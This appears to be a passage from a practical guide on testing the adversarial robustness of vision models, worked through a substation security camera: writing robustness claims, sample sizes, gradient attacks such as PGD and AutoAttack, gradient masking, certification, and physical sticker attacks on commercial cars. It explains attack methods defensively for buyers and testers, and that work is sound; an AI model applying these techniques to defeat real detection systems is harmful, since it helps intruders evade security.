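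Even similar products may need to withstand different changes to their inputs. The paper compares two studies of neural networks that read medical images. In the first, researchers looking for kidney cancer attacked their network with six methods at three strengths each, because they regarded tampering with digital slides as a plausible risk. In the second, researchers trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays. Both groups used the same measure of accuracy before and after the change. But a standard that required the kidney study's test for every product would have missed the X-ray network's most likely problem, and one that required the X-ray study's test would have missed the kidney network's.

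The vague wording is reasonable because the Act covers exam marking, medical devices and power grids, and a limit of 1 per cent on successful attacks would be far too strict for some of these and far too lax for others. A law that named particular attacks would also be out of date by the time it applied. Tamponi and colleagues accept general standards as a useful shared core. They also want domain-specific standards, each with a list of relevant changes to test, and an online repository of methods that providers can add to.

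The proposal would give providers more guidance, but they would still choose many of the tests themselves and would have an obvious reason to choose ones their products pass. The proposal would also take years. A buyer does not have to wait, because it knows what the lawmakers could not: where the camera hangs, who might want to get past it, and how serious a miss would be.

### Auditing a claim instead of a system

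Owotogbe and colleagues offer a more practical starting point, which is for auditors to judge specific robustness claims instead of whether a system is "robust" overall. Each claim includes an *acceptance criterion*, the result that counts as good enough. In one of their examples, a classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when test images contain a stated amount of random noise. Passing that test would not show that the classifier can handle blur or fog, let alone an attacker.

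Researchers screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and drew 43 requirements for audits from them. Two of these are that an audit state and justify its exclusions, and that it include an independent review by someone with enough access to judge the claim. The reviewer may need access to more than the model. What the researchers call outside-the-box access also lets auditors read the developer's code, documents and internal test results.

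The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements. About 81 per cent of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the comments led the team to add a 44th requirement, on parts and services from outside suppliers.

This is weak evidence that the method works. The team invited 1,720 people it found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and about 8 per cent replied, presumably those most interested in the subject. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit should define its scope because they didn't have to pay for one. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real robustness audits. Still, a precise claim is useful regardless of the survey, because two people who read it can agree on whether a test result contradicts it.

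### A claim for the substation camera

The power company could write its claim as follows. The figures are invented, and another site would need different ones.

| Part of the claim | Substation camera |
|---|---|
| System | The named camera model with its software version and alarm setting, mounted four metres up and connected to the guards' alarm |
| Task | Sound the alarm within five seconds when a person enters the 20-metre strip outside the fence, by day or night |
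| Permitted attacks | One person on foot, who has bought and studied the same camera, may crawl, wear anything, and carry a torch or a screen of up to one metre by two. They may not touch the camera or enter the network |
| Metric | Attack success rate: attempts that cross the strip without an alarm, divided by all attempts |
| Threshold | Below 1 per cent for each attack method tested |
| Confidence | 95 per cent, with the number of attempts fixed in advance |
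| Clean-performance floor | At least 99 per cent of ordinary walkers detected, and fewer than two false alarms a week |

The first row includes the connection to the guards because a vendor might otherwise test only the model, on stored images. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that failures can come from the way components interact. For example, a model may recognise the intruder in every frame while the software that processes its output drops the alarm as a duplicate. The claim excludes network break-ins, an omission the company can justify if it has paid for a separate penetration test.

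Without the last row, a useless camera could pass, because no attack succeeds if the alarm sounds all day. A vendor could improve its result by making the camera more sensitive before the test, which would also cause more false alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. With one real intruder a year and two false alarms a week, guards would answer about 105 alarms a year to find that intruder. The company might well decide that two false alarms a week is too many.

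The company also has to test the floor. If 299 ordinary walkers cross the strip and the camera detects all of them, the company can claim at least 99 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence. For false alarms, it can run the camera for four weeks and should accept no more than three. A camera that averages two false alarms a week would average eight in that time, and if they occur independently, it has only a 4 per cent chance of producing three or fewer.

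### How many attempts make a pass

Suppose testers try one method of getting past the camera 300 times and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero, since they may have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

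(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is 0.99 per cent, just under the company's threshold. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of it. Thirty clean attempts, which might be all that a day's trial allows, give a bound of 9.5 per cent. To get below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need 2,995 clean attempts.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a camera with a true attack success rate of 1 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through this test without a miss. It does not mean that the camera has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

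One successful attack in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the camera fails. Vendors have grounds to complain, because the test would often reject acceptable cameras. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, half the contract's limit, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts is 0.995³⁰⁰, or only 22 per cent. The company would therefore reject such a camera nearly four times out of five.

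More attempts make the test fairer, because the company can then tolerate a success or two and keep the same protection:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

In every row, a camera with a true rate of 1 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The vendor and the buyer can negotiate who pays for the extra attempts, but they should choose a row before testing starts. If the testers plan 299 attempts, see one success and only then decide to continue to 473, such a camera's chance of passing rises above 5 per cent.

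Repeating the whole test causes the same problem. A camera with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the vendor may take the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report every run and explain what it changed before trying again.

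### When the attacker can try again

A system that passes at 1 per cent can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In 100 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. A spammer can make that many attempts at almost no risk.

At the substation, a failed attempt sets off an alarm. Suppose guards catch the intruder after half of the failed attempts, and otherwise the intruder escapes and tries again. The chance of ever getting past the camera is then about 2 per cent, even if the intruder is willing to keep trying for years. For this site, it might be better to spend money on faster guards than on an improved camera.

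A buyer can work backwards from the number of attempts to the pass mark. Suppose an attacker gets k attempts without being stopped, and the buyer wants to keep the chance of any success below 5 per cent. The success rate per attempt must satisfy (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ 0.95. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, the testers need n clean attempts, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4 × k

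Each attempt the attacker gets therefore adds about 58 clean tests to the number required. Ten attempts require 585 clean tests, and 100 require 5,841. Software can run that many against a spam filter overnight, but it is impractical to have people crawl towards a fence 5,841 times. It is usually easier to reduce k, the number of attempts, for instance by locking an account after a few failures or sending a guard to look at every alarm.

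### What the upper bound leaves out

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers make ten disguises and use each one 30 times, for 300 attempts in total. If each disguise either always works or never does, the 29 repeats add almost no information, and ten failed disguises give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the success rate. Running the same image file through the same software 300 times provides even less information, because the software will normally give the same answer every time.

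Pooling results from different attack methods can also mislead. If testers try five methods 60 times each without success, the pooled bound is about 1 per cent, but it holds only for an attacker who picks among the five at random. The bound for any single method is 4.9 per cent. This is why the threshold in the substation claim applies "for each attack method tested". Reaching a 1 per cent bound for each of five methods would take about 1,500 attempts in total.

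A real opponent looks for a disguise that works rather than picking one at random. If 999 of 1,000 possible disguises never work and one always does, testers who choose a disguise at random for each attempt have a true success rate of 0.1 per cent and a 74 per cent chance of finishing 300 attempts without a success. Their report would then correctly put the average success rate below 1 per cent. But an intruder who has bought the same camera can try the disguises at home, find the one that works, and get past the substation's camera every time.

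More random attempts would help in this small example, because the testers would eventually find the bad disguise. But in practice nobody can list every disguise, let alone sample from the list fairly. The upper bound applies to the average over whatever the testers sampled, not to the best attack they left out. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent does not help, since it only guards against an unlucky sample.

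The testers can narrow the gap by working in two stages. First they search for the best attack they can, with the same access as the attacker in the threat model: their own copy of the camera, its alarm output, and time to practise. Then they stop improving the attack and measure it on new attempts, with different people and in different weather. They should exclude the search attempts from the final count, because they kept changing the attack in response to those results.

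The bound then applies to an attack that someone has tried hard to make work, which is much closer to what the company wants to know. A more skilful attacker might still find a better attack, so the claim should record how hard the testers looked, for example "two testers with experience of attacking vision systems, for ten working days, with a copy of the camera". This helps a buyer compare two vendors, because no successes after a month's search is much better evidence than no successes after an afternoon's, even though both produce the same upper bound.

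Even a long search would find a backdoor only by luck, because the National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

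## Attacking the model in software

Testers can begin looking for the best attack on the substation camera in software. They load the camera's model, give it stored pictures of people at the fence, and alter the pixels directly. They can try thousands of altered pictures overnight without staging intrusions at the site. This gives them more power than an intruder at the fence, who can't set individual pixels without also breaking into the network. A model that fails in software may therefore still detect intruders at the site, but the testers learn from its failures which weaknesses to try there.

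### Setting the limit and the starting point

The testers begin by fixing how much they may change each picture. The usual limit, ε, applies to the largest change in any one number, a measure that mathematicians call ℓ∞ ("ell infinity"). Other measures suit other attacks. Suppose an attack changes three numbers in a picture by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result here | What a limit on it allows |
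|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.03 | Faint changes to every pixel |
| ℓ₂ | Square root of the sum of the squares | 0.047 | A small total change, spread out or concentrated |
| ℓ₁ | Sum of the sizes | 0.08 | Larger changes to a few pixels |
| ℓ₀ | Count of the changed numbers | 3 | Any change at all to a few pixels |

A robustness claim should specify how the size of a change is measured as well as the limit on that size, because a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

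Next, the testers run unaltered pictures the vendor hasn't seen and record the share the model gets right, its clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can't be higher than this, since a picture the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. The testers can also use this run to catch mistakes in the set-up. If clean accuracy is far below the vendor's figure, they may have fed in pixel values from 0 to 255 where the model expects 0 to 1, which would make any attack results worthless.

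A classifier gives each picture one label, so a wrong label is an obvious failure. A detector, like the one in the camera, draws boxes around objects and gives each a confidence score, so the testers have to decide what counts as a miss. For the substation, they could sensibly count a miss when no box over the person scores high enough to sound the alarm.

### Following the gradient

To defeat the baggage scanner with 1,000 measurements, the attacker moved each measurement in the direction that lowered the score. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but software can work out the equivalent for one particular picture. The result is the *gradient*, a list of how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind, follows the gradient in small steps:

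xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

- xₜ is the picture after t steps, and x₀ is the original.
- y is the correct answer, such as "person".
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, with one entry for each pixel value.
- "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
- α is the size of the step.
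- Π, the projection, pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original and keeps every value between 0 and 1.

Imagine a tiny camera that sees only three pixels, a, b and c, and reports a person when this score is above zero:

score = 0.70 − 0.8a + 0.1b − 0.3c

The original picture is (0.50, 0.20, 0.98). Its score is 0.026, so the camera reports a person. The tester sets ε to 0.03 and α to 0.02, and uses the negative of the score as the loss, which makes the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.3). One step turns the picture into (0.52, 0.18, 1.00) and lowers the score to 0.002. The next step goes like this:

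1. The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1, +1).
2. Adding 0.02 times these signs gives (0.54, 0.16, 1.02).
3. The values for a and b are now 0.04 from the original, so the projection pulls them back to 0.53 and 0.17. It also lowers c to 1.00, the top of the scale.

The new picture, (0.53, 0.17, 1.00), scores −0.007, and the camera no longer reports a person.

The gradient of this toy camera never changes, so one step of 0.03 would have worked equally well. In a real network, the gradient changes with the picture, so the software has to recalculate it at every step. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, used 100 steps of 2/255 each with ε set to 8/255, the usual limit for research on small photographs. An attack needs four steps of that size to reach the limit.

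### Attacks that need no gradient

A tester can imitate a black-box attacker with a random search, which alters a patch of the image, keeps the change if the score for "person" falls, and otherwise undoes it and tries another. The tester can also use a transfer attack, which is developed on a substitute model. Testers with full access to the model should run these attacks too, because they can still work when something in the model makes the gradient unreliable.

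AutoAttack, a package that Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines gradient attacks with random search. It has four parts:

- *APGD-CE* is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its loss, cross-entropy, rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.
- *APGD-DLR* is the same attack with a loss based on the gap between the model's scores for right and wrong answers, divided by a measure of how spread out the scores are.
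- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- *Square* is a random search that alters square patches and uses no gradient.

The second loss is needed because an overconfident model can make the first one fail. If the model gives the correct answer a probability extremely close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so it leaves the picture unchanged and the tester records that the picture survived. A vendor could cause this, by accident or on purpose, by multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000. That doesn't change the second loss, because the gap and the spread grow by the same factor.

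With AutoAttack, the tester also has no step sizes to choose, which makes the test harder to weaken. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 defended models. All but one were less robust than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

### Attacking the defence itself

A standard package contains nothing designed for the product being tested. Suppose the camera's maker adds a defence that rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before the model receives it. A value of 0.54 becomes 0.5. Raising it to 0.541 doesn't change the model's input, so the gradient is zero and PGD again leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising it to 0.56 gives 0.6 after rounding, which turns a change of 0.02 into a change of 0.1. The rounding hides the gradient without removing the weakness, and for this pixel it makes the attack stronger.

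A tester who knows about the rounding can get around it by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, then testing the altered picture on the complete system. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described hidden gradients as a systematic problem in 2018 and, according to Talluri, broke seven defences from a single machine-learning conference that year.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to withstand attack, shows how much such attacks matter. Its standard test is AutoAttack, but it also records the lowest accuracy produced by any other attack. In its CIFAR-10 table, as of 2 April 2026, the model with the highest AutoAttack score kept 75.28 per cent accuracy. An attack that worked around part of the model's design, much like the rounding trick, reduced this to 73.10 per cent. The model therefore ranks second, though a buyer relying on AutoAttack alone would have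 ranked it first.

Other entries fell further. One model, built on an earlier one, kept 71.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.20 per cent when testers added attacks transferred from the earlier model. The accuracy of another, whose network passes on only its strongest signals, fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent when testers ran APGD-CE with one restart and Square with 30 restarts.

Defences that use randomness need repeated tests because their results vary from run to run. Some products, for example, clean each picture with an image generator before classifying it. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found these defences collapsed once testers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs. Talluri suggests at least 50 runs for each picture.

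No standard procedure covers all defences, so the tester has to work out what each part of a defence does and how an attacker could get round it. The buyer should include a contract term requiring the vendor to disclose the defence, and should pay for enough of the tester's time to study it.

### Combining the results in a curve

After running several attacks, the testers should record the worst result for each picture. Suppose they attack 1,000 pictures in two ways. The model gets 600 right under one attack and 620 right under the other, but only 500 right under both. Its robust accuracy is 50 per cent, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given picture. Averaging the two results would overstate it at 61 per cent.

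The testers should also repeat the attacks at several strengths. In this invented example, they try a weak attack and a strong one on the same model:

| ε | Accuracy under the weak attack | Accuracy under the strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 65% | 30% |
| 12/255 | 50% | 10% |
| 16/255 | 40% | 0% |
| No limit | 25% | 0% |

If the contract demands 60 per cent accuracy at 8/255, the model passes under the weak attack and fails badly under the strong one. The bottom row, where the change to the image has no limit, shows which attack to believe, which a single figure at 8/255 could not do. Without a limit, the tester could replace a picture of a person with a picture of an empty field, which no classifier should label "person", so any remaining accuracy comes from a fault in the attack.

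### Checking that the attack works

Testers can catch many misleading results with a few cheap checks:

| Check | What should happen | Likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the change | Accuracy falls to zero | Faulty attack or hidden gradient |
| Increase ε gradually | Accuracy never rises | The attack gets stuck |
| Use ten times as many steps | Accuracy hardly changes | The earlier run stopped too soon |
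| Compare with a random search | The gradient attack does at least as well | Hidden gradient |
| Attack an ordinary, undefended model | Accuracy falls to about zero | Faulty attack software |

For the last check, the testers can download models from RobustBench and try to reproduce their published scores. RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 0.0 per cent, so an attack that leaves it with 20 per cent accuracy isn't ready for use on a product.

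Faulty software is common. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. The code came from six public libraries and from the researchers who invented the attacks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per picture. This allows about 1,000 steps, since each step of a typical attack uses one forward pass to get the answer and one backward pass to get the gradient.

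For each picture, the team recorded the smallest change with which any of the attacks succeeded. Together these gave a curve for the best known attack, which they used to give every implementation an *optimality* score:

optimality = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the best curve)

B is the clean accuracy multiplied by the ε at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. In the invented example above, with ε in units of 1/255, B is 90 × 16 = 1,440. The area under the curve is 1,040 for the weak attack and 580 for the strong one. If the strong attack is the best known, the weak attack scores (1,440 − 1,040) / (1,440 − 580), or 47 per cent.

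The same attack scored very differently in different libraries. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₁ limit, the original version of APGD scored 90.9 per cent, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a popular library, scored 26 per cent. ART's version started from five random points instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller changes. With an ℓ∞ limit, the scores were closer, at 97.5 and 77.5 per cent. The cap on passes caused much of ART's shortfall, so a tester who allowed more passes would probably lose less by using it.

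The inventors' own code wasn't always the best version of an attack either. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original APGD scored 39.1 per cent with an ℓ∞ limit, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97 per cent. The two used different losses by default. Single-step attacks also did poorly, with an ℓ∞ score of 62.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6 per cent for the best attack.

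Removing the limit exposed some of the bad implementations, since an attack that fails without one is faulty. One attack in the library Foolbox still failed on more than half the pictures. ART's version of APGD for ℓ₁ succeeded on 98.8 per cent, close enough to 100 that a hurried tester would have passed it. An attack can also pass this check and still be weak.

No implementation matched the best known attack across all the models, which is another reason to combine several. The benchmark covers only image classifiers and gradient attacks with default settings, and the best known attack may fall some way short of the best possible one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, warns against relying on off-the-shelf attack code without validating it, especially where safety or regulation is at stake.

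### Trying more than one kind of change

Talluri's open-source system, Auto-ART, automates much of this work. It first screens a model for hidden gradients and general weakness, then attacks it under five kinds of limit: ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ∞, changes in position or angle, and changes in the picture's content. Talluri tried it on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, most of them trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

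The models' robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over the different kinds of change than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst kind for each model. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, but that gap is 11.2 points according to the results section.

The size of the drop depends on the limits chosen, because there is no natural way to decide which ℓ₁ limit is as severe as an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The measured drop could also be too small, because one of the two ℓ₂ attacks was DeepFool, and two versions of DeepFool are among the five worst ℓ₂ implementations in AttackBench. Other work supports the general finding. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, by Dai and colleagues, in which the worst-case result was below random guessing even for models whose average results had improved.

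The screening results are weaker evidence. One part of the screen measures how far apart the model keeps its classes internally, compared with the spread inside each class. This measure ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack, in a small fraction of the time. Another part looks for hidden gradients, and the full screen caught 92 per cent of 12 known cases. But Talluri chose the threshold for its main signal to reach that rate on hidden-gradient cases, so the rate on new cases could well be lower.

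That main signal is also an odd choice. It flags a model when its gradient is large, but an overconfident or rounded model has a gradient near zero, so the signal would miss it. The screen's two other signals, one of which compares white-box and black-box attacks, may catch such a model if both flag it. Talluri also misreports one network's robust accuracy as 60.27 per cent. RobustBench gives 62.79 per cent for that network and 60.27 per cent for another from the same paper. Since this is a preprint by a single author, tested only on tiny photographs, a buyer should use the screen to decide what to attack first, not as a reason to skip the attacks.

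### What the best public models achieve

On 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71 per cent under the best attacks known with an ε of 8/255. The undefended model classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly but got every attacked picture wrong. A well-known defended model from 2018 classified 44.04 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. Researchers have since raised robust accuracy by about 30 percentage points, partly by using far more training data, including 300 million artificial images for the leading model.

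Accuracy under attack is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top-ranked model on RobustBench as of 3 April 2026 classified 42.66 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 75.22 per cent of unaltered pictures.

Attackers can make even the leading CIFAR-10 model misclassify about 21 per cent of the pictures it would otherwise get right, while the substation claim allows less than 1 per cent. Telling a person from an empty field may be easier than sorting photographs into ten classes, but a company that applied that pass mark to pixel-level attacks would risk rejecting every camera on the market. It would do better to secure the link between the camera and the model, to keep attackers from reaching the pixels, and apply the strict pass mark only to what an intruder can do at the fence.

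A high leaderboard rank is also only a rough guide to performance in service. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness measures are poor indicators of how models perform against real adversaries.

### Proof instead of attack

A failed attack doesn't show that a picture is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit. *Certification* proves mathematically that no permitted change to a given picture can alter the model's answer, and the share of pictures with such a proof is a lower limit.

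The absolute values of the baggage scanner's weights add up to 10, so changing each input by up to ε can lower the score by at most 10ε. A bag with a bomb scores 0.5. If ε is 0.04, the score can't fall below 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the alarm will sound however the attacker changes the inputs within that limit. This short proof covers all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which are too many to test.

A neural network is harder to verify. *Formal verification* software starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer. To simplify the calculation, many methods assume that all the units in a layer could reach their worst values at the same time. This makes the ranges too wide, so the software may fail to prove that a safe picture is safe. Exact methods avoid this problem but quickly become too slow. Talluri restricts formal verification in Auto-ART to networks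 with fewer than a million parameters, while the networks at the top of RobustBench are many times larger.

RobustBench includes one model whose developers trained it to make such proofs easier. They proved that it is robust on 32.24 per cent of the test pictures, and it got 32.64 per cent right under attack, so the true figure lies between the two. Testers can't measure the leading model's robustness nearly as precisely. But the provable model gets only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures right, too few for it to be useful in a security camera.

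*Randomised smoothing* works on networks of any size. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the vote is clear enough, no small change to the picture can overturn it. The proof covers every change with an ℓ₂ size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts p into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies all get the answer "person". By the same arithmetic as for a run of clean attempts, p is 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so R is about 0.62. With only 100 copies, all getting "person", R would be about 0.38.

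How large a change 0.62 allows depends on the size of the picture. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and the proof covers changes of up to 2.8/255 to all of them at once, about a third of the usual ε. A full high-definition frame has 6.2 million numbers. If an attacker changes them all equally, the proof covers only about a sixteenth of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. For the camera, the proof would mostly cover changes to small parts of the frame.

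The vote must also run when the system is in service, because the proof applies to the vote, not the model alone. For a camera that takes 25 frames a second, a vote over 100 copies of each frame would require running the model 2,500 times a second. The noise also usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures.

The biggest limitation for a buyer is that the proof covers only small changes to the picture and doesn't show that the model's answer is right. An intruder behind a sheet of cardboard changes the picture by far more than any provable radius. Nobody can define "a person near a fence" mathematically, so the software can prove only that the answer stays the same around each test picture. The software may also have bugs, and Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found some in three established verifiers. For the substation, certification could be a useful extra if faint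 changes to the video are a real threat, but it can't replace running the attacks.

### Tools a buyer can use

Most of the software is free. In AttackBench, the best implementations mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the attacks' inventors. The RobustBench library gives testers defended models to practise on, and its maintainers invite people with better attacks to submit them. Computing time for a standard test costs little. Talluri lists about an hour and a half (5,420 seconds) for a full AutoAttack run against a large CIFAR-10 network on one data-centre processor. The main expense is the specialist who adapts the attack to the product.

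Buyers without such a specialist have fewer options. *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) presents a workbench for trying attacks quickly and interactively, and notes that non-experts lack tools for designing one-off attacks in realistic situations.

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. The engineer states the largest acceptable drop in performance for a given strength of change to the test data, then applies the change and measures the drop. If the drop is slightly too large, the engineer can weaken the change until the model stays within the limit.

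Weakening the change helps show how much a model can withstand, but basing acceptance on it is risky because a vendor could report the weaker setting as the requirement, so the buyer should fix the required strength in advance. The programme's attack tool also relies on ART and includes DeepFool, and ART's version of DeepFool was one of the weak implementations in AttackBench. The partners have used the procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting but have kept the detailed results confidential.

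American utilities can also use Mjölnir, a government service introduced in April 2026 in the US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The department's cyber security office developed it with the laboratory. Utilities, grid operators, vendors and researchers can upload a model and run adversarial tests on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, whether it might expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. The department expects users to run the same tests on competing models to see which is most robust, and by how much.

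A common test would help a utility choose between vendors who each report results from an attack they chose themselves. But the department's announcement lists no attacks and gives no results, so a utility should ask which attacks Mjölnir runs, whether they use gradients, and whether anyone can adapt them to a product's defences. The utility also needs the vendor's permission to upload the model, and should get it in the contract. Many of a utility's models forecast demand or equipment failures and give a number instead of a label, so the utility has to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack before it compares scores. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a companion testbed for language models and AI agents that was added in July.

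## Testing with physical objects and the whole system

An intruder at the substation has to print and carry a pattern that still fools the model after daylight, the lens and the camera's processing have changed it. Even if the model misses the intruder, another part of the system may raise the alarm. An attack that nearly always works on the model file can therefore fail at the substation. The system can also fail even if its model withstands every pixel attack, because a bright torch may blind the camera.

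### What comes between the pattern and the alarm

A printed pattern loses detail as the camera gets farther away. Suppose the camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, and the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels wide for the model. At 20 metres the view is about 23 metres wide, so each pixel in the smaller frame covers 3.6 centimetres and a person half a metre wide takes up 14 pixels. Any detail in the pattern smaller than a pixel blurs into a flat colour. At five metres, each pixel covers 0.9 centimetres, and much more of the pattern remains visible. The patches on the Jeep failed at higher altitudes for the same reason.

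A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and sun, shade and rain alter the colours it can reproduce. Attackers allow for this by designing a pattern that works on average over many simulated positions, angles and levels of brightness. An ordinary pixel attack doesn't account for these changes, so if it fails when printed, that doesn't show the camera is safe from a better attack.

The alarm rule can matter more than the model. Suppose a disguise hides an intruder in 90 per cent of frames, independently, and the intruder is in view for five seconds at 25 frames a second. If one detection sounds the alarm, the chance of going undetected in all 125 frames is 0.9¹²⁵, or about one in 500,000. If the vendor requires detections in three successive frames to reduce false alarms, the intruder gets through about 90 per cent of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the real figures would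 be less extreme, but a test of the model alone would give the same score under either rule.

A second sensor can improve or worsen detection, depending on how the system combines the signals. Suppose the disguise hides an intruder from the camera half the time and a fence sensor misses one intruder in ten. If either device can trigger the alarm, the intruder succeeds in 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, of attempts. If both must agree, the intruder succeeds in 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent, which is worse than using the camera alone. Testers should therefore count the alarms that reach the guards, with every setting as it will be in service.

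### The stages of a trial

Field trials are slow, and some attacks could hurt someone. Testers therefore usually start with simulation and move on to hardware in the loop, which means real equipment connected to artificial surroundings. For the substation camera, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the testers do | What they can learn | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Insert patterns into recorded or computer-generated video and run the vendor's software on it | Which of thousands of patterns, angles and distances deserve a closer look | Faults in the lens, print, weather or wiring that nobody simulated |
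| Hardware in the loop | Point the real camera at printed patterns or a screen in a laboratory, with the real alarm unit attached | Effects of the lens, compression, delays and alarm settings | Sunlight, long distances, wind, and how guards react |
| Field trial | Have people approach the fence with the best disguises | Whether the installed system raises the alarm under the conditions on those days | Rare weather, other seasons, and attacks the testers did not bring |

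A screen is dimmer than daylight, and the camera may pick up its pixel grid. Before trying an attack, the testers should play ordinary footage on the screen and check that the camera detects people about as well as it does outdoors. If it doesn't, a missed detection during the attack is weak evidence that the attack worked, because the screen may have caused the miss.

The field trial also needs comparisons. An intruder who gets past the camera behind a patterned board may have succeeded because of the board itself rather than its pattern, so the testers should also send people with a plain board of the same size and people with no board. If the plain board works equally well, the company has a simpler attack to worry about. The testers should mix the three kinds of attempt through the day so that they don't mistake an effect of the evening light for an effect of the pattern.

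When an attack works in simulation but fails in a physical test, the testers should find out why before they drop it. The failure shows a real defence if a second sensor caught the intruder, but not if the pattern was too small or too faint, which an intruder can fix after one rehearsal.

### Doctored road signs and commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published attacks on academic models and tried them on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Each car reads road signs with a camera and shows them to the driver. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave five pairings of car and sign.

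The team chose three attacks that hide a sign with printed stickers. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt each attack and checked that it worked on the academic models about as well as reported, or better. They had no access to the cars' internal systems, so they designed every pattern on a substitute model, using two substitutes for each attack. That made six patterns for each sign and 30 combinations in all. They drove past each one three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

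All the cars recognised the ordinary signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign. The other two hid it on all three runs, and both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers when the attacks were used against models they weren't designed for.

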